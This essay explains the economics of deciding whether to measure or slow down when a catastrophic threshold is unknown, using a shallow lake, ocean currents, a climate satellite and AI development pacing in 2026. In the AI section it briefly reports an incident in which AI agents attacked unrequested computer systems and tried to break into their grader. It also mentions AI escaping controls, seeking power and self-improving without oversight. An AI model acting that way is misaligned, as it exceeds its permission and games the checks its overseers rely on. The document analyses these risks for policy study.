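# Measure First or Slow Down When the Location of a Catastrophic Threshold Is Unknown

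## The choice between measuring and slowing down

Some activities are useful up to a certain level and disastrous beyond it, and often nobody knows where that level is. Fishing, emitting greenhouse gases and letting waste run into a lake can all have such a threshold. Whoever controls the activity can try to find the threshold, limit the activity, or do some of both. Economists have studied this choice formally since the 1970s, mostly for pollution and natural resources. In 2026 it also became a practical question for companies that build advanced AI.

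A shallow lake is the standard case. Farms around it let fertiliser run off into the water, which saves them the cost of dealing with it, and for years the water stays clear. Li, Crépin and Lindahl (2024), in *The Economics of Tipping Points*, describe the trouble with the arrangement: nutrients build up slowly until, at some level, the lake turns murky, and the fishing and swimming suffer. A common way to write the change in the lake's stock of nutrients, x, is

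dx/dt = u − δx + v · xᵅ / (zᵅ + xᵅ)

Here u is the inflow from the farms and δ is the rate at which the lake loses nutrients. The last term is the nutrients the lake releases from its own bed. It is close to zero when x is well below a critical stock z and approaches a maximum, v, when x is well above z. The exponent α sets how sharp the change is.

In an invented example, the lake loses nutrients at a rate of half its stock per year, and the bed releases 8 tonnes a year whenever the stock is above 40 tonnes. While the farms put in less than 20 tonnes a year, the stock settles below 40 and the water stays clear. At 21 tonnes, the stock rises past 40 and the bed starts releasing its 8 tonnes. Returning to 20 then doesn't clear the lake, because the stock now falls below 40 only if the farms put in less than 12. Economists call this hysteresis. If the bed released more than 20 tonnes a year,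 even closing every farm would not clear the lake.

A *threshold* is a level of some activity or stock beyond which a catastrophe follows or becomes much more likely. Li and colleagues call this a "tipping point". *Restraint* means slowing, capping or stopping movement towards the threshold. An *irreversible step* is one that people cannot undo, or can undo only with great difficulty, once they discover its harm. The farms' twenty-first tonne is close to irreversible. An *indicator* is a quantity that people measure hoping it will show how near the threshold is, such as the concentration of phosphorus in the water.

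The *known-safe level* is the highest level already reached without crossing the threshold, provided that any harm would have shown at once. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, illustrate this condition with a skater who enjoys going faster and farther out on ice that gets thinner along the way. A first crack triggers the catastrophe, but the ice breaks only some time later, so a skater who cannot hear the crack learns little from not having fallen through yet. Liski and Salanié suggest that the Greenland ice sheet may be in this position. Warming could have passed the point of runaway melting in the 1970s or could still be short of it, and the delay makes it hard to tell which. The condition can also fail because the threshold shifts with outside circumstances. A level that did no harm last year can then do harm this year, so no level is wholly safe.

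### A running example

In a simple hypothetical case, the threshold is fixed, and crossing it causes harm that is visible immediately. Before the activity begins, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10. The activity has since reached 5 without harm, so 5 is the known-safe level.

People's *prior* is the set of probabilities they hold before seeing a piece of evidence, and their *posterior* is the set they hold afterwards. Under the prior, the threshold has a 0.1 chance of lying between 5 and 6. Reaching 5 without crossing the threshold rules out all lower values, which held half of the probability, so the posterior chance that the next unit crosses it is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Lemoine and Traeger applied the same rule to global temperature in a 2014 model that Li and colleagues review. In that model, the chance of crossing in the next period is the planned rise divided by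 the distance from today's temperature to the highest possible threshold. Each safe step makes the next one riskier because fewer possible values remain, so going from 6 to 7 would carry a chance of 0.25.

A safe step of one unit gains 10, crossing the threshold loses 100, and holding still gives 0. With a 20% chance of crossing, a step taken without measuring is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average, so holding still is better. The step would be better than holding still only if the chance of crossing were below 1 in 11. Retreating to 4 would not reduce the risk, since 5 is already safe. Li and colleagues report the same pattern in models of resource use, where the best policy over a range of levels is to stay at the current level.

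Staying put also means missing possible gains, though nobody ever observes the loss. If the threshold is at 9.5, staying put gives up four more safe steps, worth 40 in total. A measurement that could distinguish a threshold at 9.5 from one at 5.5 would therefore be valuable, and one can calculate the most that it would be worth giving up to get it.

### Four policies

Suppose a survey could locate the threshold exactly but would take two years, and the level normally rises by one unit a year. There are four possible policies.

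| Policy | Level after two years | Chance of having crossed by then | Gain by then if all goes well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on and measure | 7 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Slow down and measure (half pace) | 6 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Stop until measured | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Restrain without measuring | 5, with no survey | 0 | 0 |

Slowing down gives the traveller time to measure, but in this example it does not reduce the risk if the traveller learns nothing and changes nothing on the way. Someone who moves from 5 to 6 in two half-steps crosses the threshold with probability 0.1 on the first and, if that goes well, 1 in 9 on the second. The overall probability is 0.2, the same as for a single step.

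A measurement helps only if someone can still act on it. Suppose the survey puts the threshold at 6.4. At full pace, the level passed 6.4 some months before the result came in, too late to prevent the disaster. At half pace, the level is at 6 when the result comes in, which leaves a little under ten months before it reaches the threshold. This is the *lead time*, the interval between the warning and the last moment at which acting on it still helps. If the people in charge need a year to change course, the half-pace survey also comes too late. The lead time can also extend past the crossing, since a skater who hears the first crack may be able to turn back while the ice holds.

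Restraining without measuring makes sense when no survey exists, or when the result would be too imprecise to change anyone's mind. It looks pointless in the table because it carries the same risk as stopping for the survey, with no prospect of later gain. Stopping until measured can turn into restraining without measuring, even if nobody decides that it should, because the stop becomes permanent if the measurement never arrives or if the only way to measure is to move.

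### The same choice in AI development

The question became pressing for AI in the second half of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. The second is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Meanwhile, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the capabilities that matter for AI research are both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.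 Access to a company's internal evidence does not solve this problem. Outside evaluators had such access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings, and that the evaluators and Anthropic's own researchers remained significantly uncertain about it.

Each of the four policies, or something close to it, has supporters. Continuing development while measuring is the ordinary practice, and Kinniment and colleagues tested models that were already public. Amodei wants companies to slow down enough to make their models safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it. Anthropic has since delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces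 the announcement. Anthropic meant to spend the time mainly on security and alignment (making a model pursue the aims its developers intend), so measurement was not the main purpose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer's pledge to "halt further model development until our dangerous capability evaluations are ready".

The closest proposal to restraint without measuring comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown. The proposal doesn't rely on an estimate of where the danger begins. The restraint would last until people know with high confidence how to build dangerous systems safely, which Lifland expects to take many years.

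People who discuss an AI threshold may mean different events. One is AI improving itself without human oversight. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid this while they remain uncertain about alignment. Another is loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop the systems they have built. A third is misuse that causes mass casualties, for example when a model gives someone enough help to make a biological weapon. Each has its own possible indicators. For self-improvement, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and where computing power goes.

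The risk of a step grows with the number of thresholds it might cross. If the next step has a 0.2 chance of crossing one threshold and, independently, a 0.2 chance of crossing another, the chance of crossing at least one is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. A measurement that rules out crossing the first still leaves a 0.2 chance of crossing the second. Slowing the general growth of capability, by contrast, guards against every threshold that depends on capability, including any that nobody has thought of. Slowing down has this advantage over measurement, but it also holds back harmless progress.

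AI thresholds may also move. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to picturing AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on choices. Whether a model can help build a weapon, for instance, depends partly on its safeguards. In the running example, the threshold is fixed and extra time only helps to find it. If safety work can move the threshold further away, extra time also allows more of that work, and most of Amodei's case for slowing down rests on this second benefit. But safety researchers need suitable models to study. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

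There may also be no threshold. Self-improvement ranges from AI that tidies up bits of code to AI that designs its successor unaided, and Amodei calls this a broad spectrum on which someone must still draw a line. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the danger without such a line. The catastrophe in its model is an irreversible loss of human control. The *hazard rate*, which is the probability of losing control in a given month if people have kept it until then, rises with capability. It has two parts. The state hazard comes from having an AI system of a given capability in the world, and it accrues every month. The step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger system, and it depends on how far capability moves, not how fast.

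When the danger is gradual, slowing down leaves the step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard, while a pause suspends the step hazard but the state hazard continues. By Gan's formula, a hazard of 1 percent a month gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe over a year. If the same progress takes two years at the same monthly hazard, the chance is about 21 percent, unless someone uses the extra year to make the models safer. A slow route can therefore be worse than a fast one, which could not happen in the running example. The quantities worth measuring also change, to the size of the hazard and the rate at which safety research lowers it. Gan notes that nobody has measured that rate, and extra time is valuable only to the extent that the rate is high.

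A single threshold can still be a reasonable simplification if the danger rises steeply enough. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) models a tipping point at which the hazard jumps from zero to a fixed rate, and defends the jump as an approximation to a hazard that rises smoothly but quickly around a critical level. People in the model can't see when they cross the tipping point. They can only infer it from whether a catastrophe has followed, and the inference depends on when they raised the level. A long period without a catastrophe at a steady level is good evidence that the tipping point is still ahead, but such a period just after a large increase is hardly any evidence.

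## What a measurement is worth before a decision

In the running example, a traveller at 5 does best to stay put, because the next step has a 20% chance of crossing the threshold and is worth −12 on average. Suppose a survey could show beforehand whether the step would cross. There is an 80% chance that the survey shows the step is safe, in which case the traveller takes it and gains 10. Otherwise the traveller stays put and gets 0. The average is 8 with the survey and 0 without it, so the survey is worth at most 8.

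The *value of information* is how much better a decision should turn out, on average, if people learn something before making it. It is called the *expected value of perfect information* when the survey or test never errs, and the *expected value of imperfect information* when it sometimes does. Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and Ronald Howard made both into standard tools of decision analysis in the 1960s.

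Let p be the chance that the step crosses the threshold, L the loss from crossing and B the gain from a safe step. Without the survey, the traveller gets the better of 0 and (1 − p)B − pL. With it, the traveller gets (1 − p)B. The difference is

(1 − p)B − max[0, (1 − p)B − pL] = min[pL, (1 − p)B]

If the traveller would otherwise step forward, a survey avoids pL, the average loss from crossing. If the traveller would otherwise stay, it adds (1 − p)B, the average benefit of the steps that turn out to be safe. The survey is worth the smaller of these two amounts. Suppose B = 10 and L = 100. With p = 0.2, the amounts are 20 and 8, so the survey is worth 8. With p = 0.05, they are 5 and 9.5, so it is worth 5. Its value peaks at about 9.1 when p is 1 in 11, where the traveller has no preference between stepping and staying.

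A worse catastrophe doesn't make the survey more valuable to a traveller who is already holding still. If L rises from 100 to a million, perfect information about the next step is still worth 8, because the traveller already avoids the loss by staying put, and the survey can only recover the missed gain.

A survey that located the threshold exactly would be worth more, because it would guide the later steps too. From 5, the number of safe whole steps is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The average is 2 steps, worth 20. A survey's value also depends on what people already know. The US Geological Survey's *The Value of Scientific Information* compares a decision made with the new data to one made with the next-best information, because people rarely have no information. A second survey that mostly repeats the first is therefore worth little, even if it is done well.

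### Why free evidence helps, and when it doesn't

The statistician I. J. Good published a well-known proof in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces the result back to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. In symbols, if r stands for a possible result of the inquiry, a for an available action and U for how well things turn out,

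Σᵣ P(r) · maxₐ E[U(a) | r] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a)]

The left side is the average outcome for someone who sees the result before choosing, and the right side is the average for someone who chooses blind. After any given result, the action that now looks best is at least as good, by the updated probabilities, as the blind choice. Because this holds for every result, it also holds on average, so the left side is at least as large as the right. It is strictly larger, and the measurement therefore has value, only if some result that could really occur would make the blind choice no longer the best one.

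The theorem requires that gathering the evidence takes no money, time or other resources, and that whatever the person learns is true. Exactly one possible result must fit each way the world might be. The person must then update by conditional probability and pick the action with the highest expected value from the same actions as before.

Even under these conditions, evidence can do harm in a particular case. Suppose the threshold is at 5.8, and a partial survey correctly shows that it is not between 5 and 5.7. The chance that the next step crosses the threshold falls from 20% to about 7%, so the traveller, who would have stayed without the survey, takes the step and crosses. But before its result is known, the survey is still worth having. It has a 14% chance of finding the threshold in the strip, in which case the traveller stays and gets 0. Otherwise the traveller steps. The average over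 all cases is 0.8 × 10 − 0.06 × 100 = 2, compared with 0 for staying without the survey.

Pettigrew also gives a case in which a person can know beforehand that true evidence will do harm. The numbers 1 to 4 are arranged in a circle, one of them is right, and a blurred reading rules out only the number opposite it. If the right number is 2, the reading leaves 1, 2 and 3. Two of these are odd, so a bet on "odd" that wins 4 or loses 6 now looks attractive, but it loses. Whatever the right number is, the reading favors the losing bet. Someone who knew which reading each number produces would see that only 2 produces this one, and would win. The case breaks the condition that exactly one result fits each possibility. Near a threshold, this means that testers need to know what their test would have shown if the threshold had been somewhere else.

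Other conditions fail more obviously. Surveys take time, and some options may disappear in the meantime, especially if somebody takes an irreversible step. People may also respond badly to a result or ignore it.

The test itself may also be dangerous. For example, a company may have to build an AI system before it can find out whether the system can escape its controls. Suppose a perfect survey of the next step has a chance q of setting off the catastrophe. Its average value is then (1 − q) × 8 − q × 100, which is positive only if q is below about 7.4%. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 100, q has to be below 0.08%. The limit is lower because a larger catastrophe greatly increases the expected loss from running the survey without increasing what the cautious traveller gains from it.

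### A test that makes mistakes

Real tests err in both directions. Suppose a test of the next step raises an alarm for 80% of the steps that would cross the threshold and clears 90% of those that would not. With p = 0.2, the possible cases are:

| | Test clears the step | Test raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Step is safe | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Step would cross | 0.04 | 0.16 |

After an alarm, the chance of crossing is 0.16 / 0.24, or two in three, so the traveller stays. After a clear result, it is 0.04 / 0.76, or about 5%, which is low enough to justify the step. The test is therefore worth 0.72 × 10 − 0.04 × 100 = 3.2. This is less than half the value of perfect information, mostly because the test misses a crossing in 4% of cases.

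Those cases weigh more as L grows. The value of following the test is 7.2 − 0.04L, which reaches zero at L = 180. Above that, even a clear result doesn't justify the step, so the traveller stays whatever the test shows and the test is worth nothing.

As the stakes grow, a test has to miss fewer dangers to be worth anything. If it still clears 90% of safe steps, the share of crossings it can miss must stay below 36/L:

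| Loss from crossing | Largest share of crossings the test can miss |
|---|---|
| 100 | 36% |
| 180 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 3.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.36% |

Showing that a test is this good is hard. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.36%, a tester would need to run the test on about 830 examples of real danger, and it would have to catch every one. There are no examples of a catastrophe that has never happened, so testers have to rely on substitutes that may not resemble it.

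A second such test can help if its errors are independent of the first's. If the traveller steps only when both tests give a clear result, together they miss 4% of crossings and clear 81% of safe steps. Using both then has some value for any loss up to 810. But if both tests miss the same crossings for the same reason, the second adds no protection.

False alarms can also make a test worthless. If p is only 1%, a traveller would step without testing. An alarm raises the chance of crossing to about 7.5%, which is still below the 1 in 11 (about 9%) that would justify staying, so the traveller would step anyway.

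All these figures assume that the traveller would otherwise make the best choice available without the test. The result is different for someone who would otherwise press on. With L = 1,000, pressing on is worth −192 on average and obeying the test is worth −32.8, so the test improves this person's prospects by about 159. Holding still is worth 0, which is better than either. Similarly, a developer may be right that testing makes continued progress much safer, but stopping may still be better.

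### The cost of waiting

Any direct cost of the test reduces its value by the same amount. If the test worth 3.2 costs 2 to run, its net value is 1.2, and if it costs 4, the traveller should not run it. The cost of delay is harder to work out because it depends on what the traveller would have done in the meantime.

Suppose waiting for a perfect survey of the next step reduces the value of everything that follows by a fixed share. With B = 10 and L = 100, measuring is worthwhile as long as this share is below the figure in the last column.

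| Chance of crossing | Best choice without the survey | Average outcome without it | Average outcome with it, before the cost of waiting | Share the wait can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Stay | 0 | 8 | Up to 100% |
| 5% | Step | 4.5 | 9.5 | Up to 53% |
| 1% | Step | 8.9 | 9.9 | Up to 10% |

When p is 20%, the traveller would not set out without the survey, so waiting only delays a gain that the survey makes possible. When p is 1%, waiting postpones a nearly certain gain, and even a modest delay loses more than the survey is worth. People who disagree about whether to wait for a measurement may therefore disagree only about p, and agree on how good the measurement is and how long it takes.

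A quick, rough test can also beat a slow, exact one. At a 5% chance of crossing, the test with the 80% and 90% rates raises the average outcome from 4.5 to 7.55. If its result is immediate, it is better than the perfect survey whenever waiting for the survey would reduce the outcome by more than about a fifth. This advantage shrinks as L grows, because the rough test misses a fifth of crossings.

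### Watching the Atlantic

Climate researchers have made such calculations for real thresholds. The best-studied case is the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface and cold water back south at depth. Many climate models predict that greenhouse gases could push it past a threshold. *Early detection of changes in the North Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Keller, Deutsch and colleagues, 2007) estimates that a confident and early prediction of this crossing could be worth orders of magnitude more than a typical ocean observation system costs.

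The very large value depends on a "confident and early" prediction, which no one has yet shown how to make. Keller and colleagues also find that ship surveys every decade or so may well fail to detect the change early, because they are too infrequent and their errors too large. Baehr, Marotzke and Keller calculate that, with an error of 3 million cubic metres of water per second, detecting a change with 95% reliability would take about 120 years with a ship survey every 20 years, and about 90 years with one every 5 years. That error is plausible for the moored instruments now at 26° north. Continuous observation would also need about 90 years, so observing more often stops helping at some point unless the errors shrink too. Calls for better instruments continue, and *AMOC Observation as Critical Infrastructure*, a 2026 policy brief, recommends planning a coordinated observing system for the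 Nordic seas.

Keller, Yohe and Schlesinger (2008) argue in *Managing the risks of climate thresholds* that even a modest slowdown in climate change could be an efficient way to raise the chance of predicting a threshold in time. They concede that slower change may also weaken the signal and make it harder to detect, but argue that the extra time can outweigh this.

The value of a prediction also depends on how people weigh bad outcomes. *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) uses an economic model of climate change in which the ocean circulation has an even chance of being sensitive to warming. In one set of runs, decision-makers find out in 2075 whether it is. Those who maximise expected welfare hardly change their emissions policy, because the threshold had little effect on their plans. Those who care only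 about the worst 1% of outcomes also hardly change theirs. The worst outcomes come mainly from a climate that warms a great deal for a given amount of carbon dioxide, so they cut emissions heavily whatever they learn about the circulation. The discovery clearly changes policy only for those who maximise expected welfare while keeping welfare in the worst outcomes above a minimum. They cut emissions further if the circulation is sensitive and ease the cuts if it isn't.

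Earlier studies with the same simple representation of the circulation had found that the threshold did affect the best policy for maximising expected welfare. McInerney and colleagues attribute the difference to lower projected carbon dioxide levels in the newer economic model. The estimated value of a measurement can thus change a lot with the economic model, even if the instrument and the ocean stay the same.

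### A satellite worth trillions

In *Using the social cost of carbon to value earth observing systems*, Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2016) estimate the dollar value of CLARREO, a proposed satellite mission that would measure the climate more accurately than existing satellites. The uncertainty in a measured warming trend is inversely proportional to the length of the record raised to the power 3/2, so doubling the record divides the uncertainty by about 2.8. With more accurate instruments, a shorter record gives the same certainty.

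In the calculation, the world carries on with business as usual until satellites show, with 95% confidence, that temperature is rising by at least 0.2°C per decade. It then switches to whichever of a few emissions policies has the highest expected net benefit. The switch comes earlier with CLARREO than with existing satellites. Cooke and colleagues value the earlier switch at $16.7 trillion if people discount future costs and benefits at 2.5% a year, $9 trillion at 3%, and $1.07 trillion at 5%. Each year of delay in launching the system loses about $250 billion, roughly 30 times the cost of tripling the world's spending on climate observation.

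These numbers are so large partly because the calculation assumes that the world would otherwise keep emitting. A test is worth more when it prevents more damage, so early learning would be worth less to a society that had already cut its emissions. The calculation also assumes that the world would make the switch soon after the evidence arrived. But people may not act on information even when they can, as a writer on the American Meteorological Society's blog observes about climate change.

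Better evidence can do harm if people respond to it badly. Cooke and colleagues also ran a version in which the trigger always leads to the most drastic emissions cuts. At a 5% discount rate, these cuts cost more than the damage they prevent, so the better satellite is worth about −$1.2 trillion because it brings the cuts on sooner. The negative value disappears when people can choose the policy after seeing the evidence, as Good's theorem requires.

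### Ranking questions about AI

In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used a related idea to decide which questions about AI risk deserve attention. They interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and asked which earlier events would change their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. From the answers they wrote 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would move their own forecast.

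A question scores highly if its answer should, on average, move the forecast a lot. A question about an event that would greatly change the forecast but almost certainly won't happen therefore scores low. McCaslin and colleagues express the score as the expected share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would resolve. The highest-scoring question, at 6.34%, was about whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual. The next, at 3.55%, was about whether AI systems will, by 2030, do things like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year or keep at least 5% of its adults from voting. A question about revenue from deep learning scored 1.68%, and one about AI systems seeking power in ways that force developers to spend more than $5 million disabling them scored 1.59%.

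Popular AI questions on two public forecasting platforms did much worse, with a top score of 0.28%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. Still, even the best question would leave most of the uncertainty in place, and a "yes" may come too late to help because the event in question would itself be a disaster.

The ranking comes from quick judgements by eight people who were relatively sceptical of AI risk. The experts, who were mostly more worried, gave more weight to whether developers had succeeded in aligning advanced AI. The project stopped collecting data in October 2023, well before the events that made pacing an actively debated issue in 2026, and the same forecasters might now rank the questions differently.

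The score also differs from the value of information in the running example, because it measures how far beliefs move and leaves out decisions. An answer could raise someone's estimate of the chance of extinction from 10% to 20% without changing what they would do, if they already favoured a pause at 10%. A much smaller shift could matter more to a company that was close to stopping. Using the ranking to choose measurements would require adding the decision-maker's options and the gains and losses from each.

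In August 2024 the forecasting platform Metaculus opened ten of the questions to the public (*Conditional Trees*, 2024). The first answers are due in 2030, when McCaslin and colleagues hope to check whether forecasters change their minds as much as they predicted they would.

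## Irreversible steps and where knowledge comes from

An irreversible step removes some of the ways to act on later information. Economists worked out what this means for people who must decide before the information arrives. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines the development of natural land. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examines a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

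Suppose a council can clear a forest now or in ten years. Clearing it now gains 3 over the first ten years. After that, there is a 0.6 chance that the cleared land is worth 10 more than the forest would have been, and a 0.4 chance that it is worth 10 less. The council will find out which at the end of the ten years, and a cleared forest doesn't grow back.

Clearing now is worth 3 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 5 on average. Waiting is better, because the council can then clear the forest only if the land turns out to be more valuable, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A council that ignored what it would learn by waiting would value clearing later at only 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and so would clear now. The difference between 6 and 2 is the *quasi-option value*, the extra value of keeping a choice open when information will arrive before the choice has to be made. Economists call the resulting case for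 holding back the *irreversibility effect*.

Waiting is better because it gives up an early gain of 3 to avoid an average loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the early gain were 5, clearing at once would be better, by 7 to 6. Arrow and Fisher claimed only that irreversibility lowers the benefits that people weigh against the costs, not that people should never do anything irreversible. Henry proved that people who replace uncertain values with their averages, as the forgetful council does, take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk.

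Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warn against treating this value as a separate benefit of preservation. It corrects a calculation that ignores learning, so adding it to one that already allows for learning would count it twice. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that it also differs from the value of information. In the forest example, the information is worth only 1, because the council would clear the forest and expect 5 without it, and expects 6 with it.

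### When learning justifies less restraint

The forest is an easy case because the council clears either all of it or none, and because clearing early affects the future only by removing the option to keep the forest. With a pollutant that builds up, people choose how much to emit, and today's emissions also directly make the future worse. The prospect of learning more later can then be a reason to emit either less or more today.

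In 1980, Larry Epstein published a general test for whether the prospect of better information should lead people to do more or less now. The test depends on how one more unit of activity in the first period would change the best outcome people can reach in the second, given what they believe by then. Better information spreads beliefs out, so someone who would have stayed at 50%, for example, ends up at either 10% or 90%. If the effect of the extra unit is a concave function of beliefs (its graph bends downwards), this spread lowers the average effect, and people should do less now. If the graph bends upwards, they should do more.

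Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, apply the test to a product that may be toxic. People consume c₁ of it now and c₂ later, and a share s of what they consume now is still around in the second period. Each unit then does damage x, which nobody knows yet. Before choosing c₂, people see a research result, y. They choose c₁ to maximise

u(c₁) + E[ max E[ v(c₂ − x(s·c₁ + c₂)) | y ] ]

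where u and v measure how much people value consumption in the two periods, and the maximum is over c₂. Better research has two opposing effects on c₁. It lets people adapt to what they find, so they expect to be better off later and have less reason to make sacrifices now. It also makes their later exposure more variable, since they will consume a lot after good news and little after bad. Cautious people prepare for that by consuming less today.

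The balance depends on two properties of v. Risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much people dislike risk. Prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how much they save when the future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues find that P must exceed 2A for better research to always call for less consumption now. For the common family of functions with constant relative risk aversion γ, prudence is (γ + 1)/c and risk aversion is γ/c, so γ must be below 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100.

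In their numerical example, the damage is equally likely to be mild or severe, and the best research they consider shifts these odds to 70:30 either way. With γ = 0.5, the prospect of this research cuts the best level of consumption today from 10 to 4. If people also can't remove the toxic stock faster than it decays, the best level falls below 2. With γ = 1, the research changes nothing unless this irreversibility limits what people can do later, in which case it lowers consumption today. With γ = 2, better research raises consumption today if there is no irreversibility, and can raise or lower it if there is.

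Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think this makes the effect look more fragile than it is. They argue that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary for the effect, and that the real exceptions are rather special. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds one exception among people who are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. In models like the one above, this is equivalent to a high γ, so the disagreement is partly about how common such preferences are. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich still judge that a general rule of keeping more options open under more uncertainty has a weak economic basis.

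Restraint can be irreversible too. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, points out that people may want to emit less now in case the damage is permanent, but may also want to spend less on pollution control in case the money is wasted. The OECD mentions fishing fleets as an example of equipment that owners can't easily convert to another use.

Suppose the town beside the shallow lake can build a treatment plant for 10, with no resale value. The farms' nutrients have an even chance of being harmful. If they are, the plant prevents damage of 4 in the first period and 20 in the second. Building it now is worth 0.5 × 24 − 10 = 2. Waiting for research and building only if the nutrients prove harmful is worth 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5. The chance to learn is a reason for less restraint now, because the town can't recover the money it spends on the plant. But if harmful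 nutrients would ruin the lake for good during the first period, a later plant would save nothing and the town should build now.

Saphores and Carr find that the amount of uncertainty matters when both kinds of irreversibility are present. When uncertainty is small, the two kinds have opposing effects and there is no simple rule. When it is large enough, people should curb emissions immediately.

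A pause in AI development also causes permanent losses. Research teams may break up, and a treatment that arrives a year late doesn't help the patients who died during that year. A pause also keeps options open only if the developers can end it. Deciding whether to pause requires weighing these losses against the harm a pause might prevent, and the irreversibility effect alone doesn't determine which is larger.

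### Knowledge that comes with time

The council learned about its land by waiting. If it could have learned only by clearing some trees, it would have had a reason to clear some. Fisher and Hanemann call learning *independent* when it doesn't require development and *dependent* when only development can produce it. An oil company off the coast of California may have to drill to find out whether there is enough oil to sell, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of a region's plants without anyone developing the region. Fisher and Hanemann thought most questions about environmental damage could also be studied without development.

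The same distinction divides two economic models of AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), a new technology makes output grow faster in every sector that adopts it, but it may also turn out to have many harmful uses. Acemoglu and Lensman call this discovery a disaster. When it happens, every sector using the technology suffers damage proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some of them can't go back to the old technology.

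At the start, there is a probability μ that a disaster will happen at some point. If it is going to happen, it arrives at a rate of λ per year. Each year without a disaster is good news, so μ falls:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20% and set λ at 0.05, which means an average wait of 20 years for a disaster if the technology can cause one. If no disaster occurs, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now exceeds its expected loss, which is the current disaster rate, μλ, times the chance that the sector couldn't switch back, times the damage from being stuck. The sectors with the least to lose switch first, and the others follow faster and faster as μ falls.

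In their illustration, the old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6%, it should take about 40 years to reach the whole economy. If it improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. The better technology should spread more slowly because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Under their formula, the first sectors should adopt the faster-improving technology after about 9 years and the slower one after about 18, so the faster one starts earlier and finishes later. The result holds only if the damage exceeds the technology's output. When the damage is smaller, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

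Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

The case for waiting depends heavily on how people learn in this model. Disasters arrive at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, so a society that hardly uses it learns just as much as one that uses it everywhere. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption for simplicity. They argue in its defence that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they also suggest that early use in a few sectors might teach something.

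### Knowledge that comes from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (by the economist Joshua Gans, 2024, not the Gan of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*) makes the opposite assumption, that people discover the harm only by using the technology. The model has two periods. Full use brings a benefit b in each period, but does damage d if the technology is harmful, where d is larger than b. The probability that it is harmful is μ. If it is, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the level of use in that period, measured from 0 (no use) to 1 (full use). The second period counts for δ times as much as the first.

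In an example with b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, using the technology is worth 1 − 3μ per period if people learn nothing, so they should adopt it when μ is below 1/3.

If they can learn from use and also stop, full use in the first period reveals any harm, and they continue only if there is none. This is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b = 1.9 − 3.9μ

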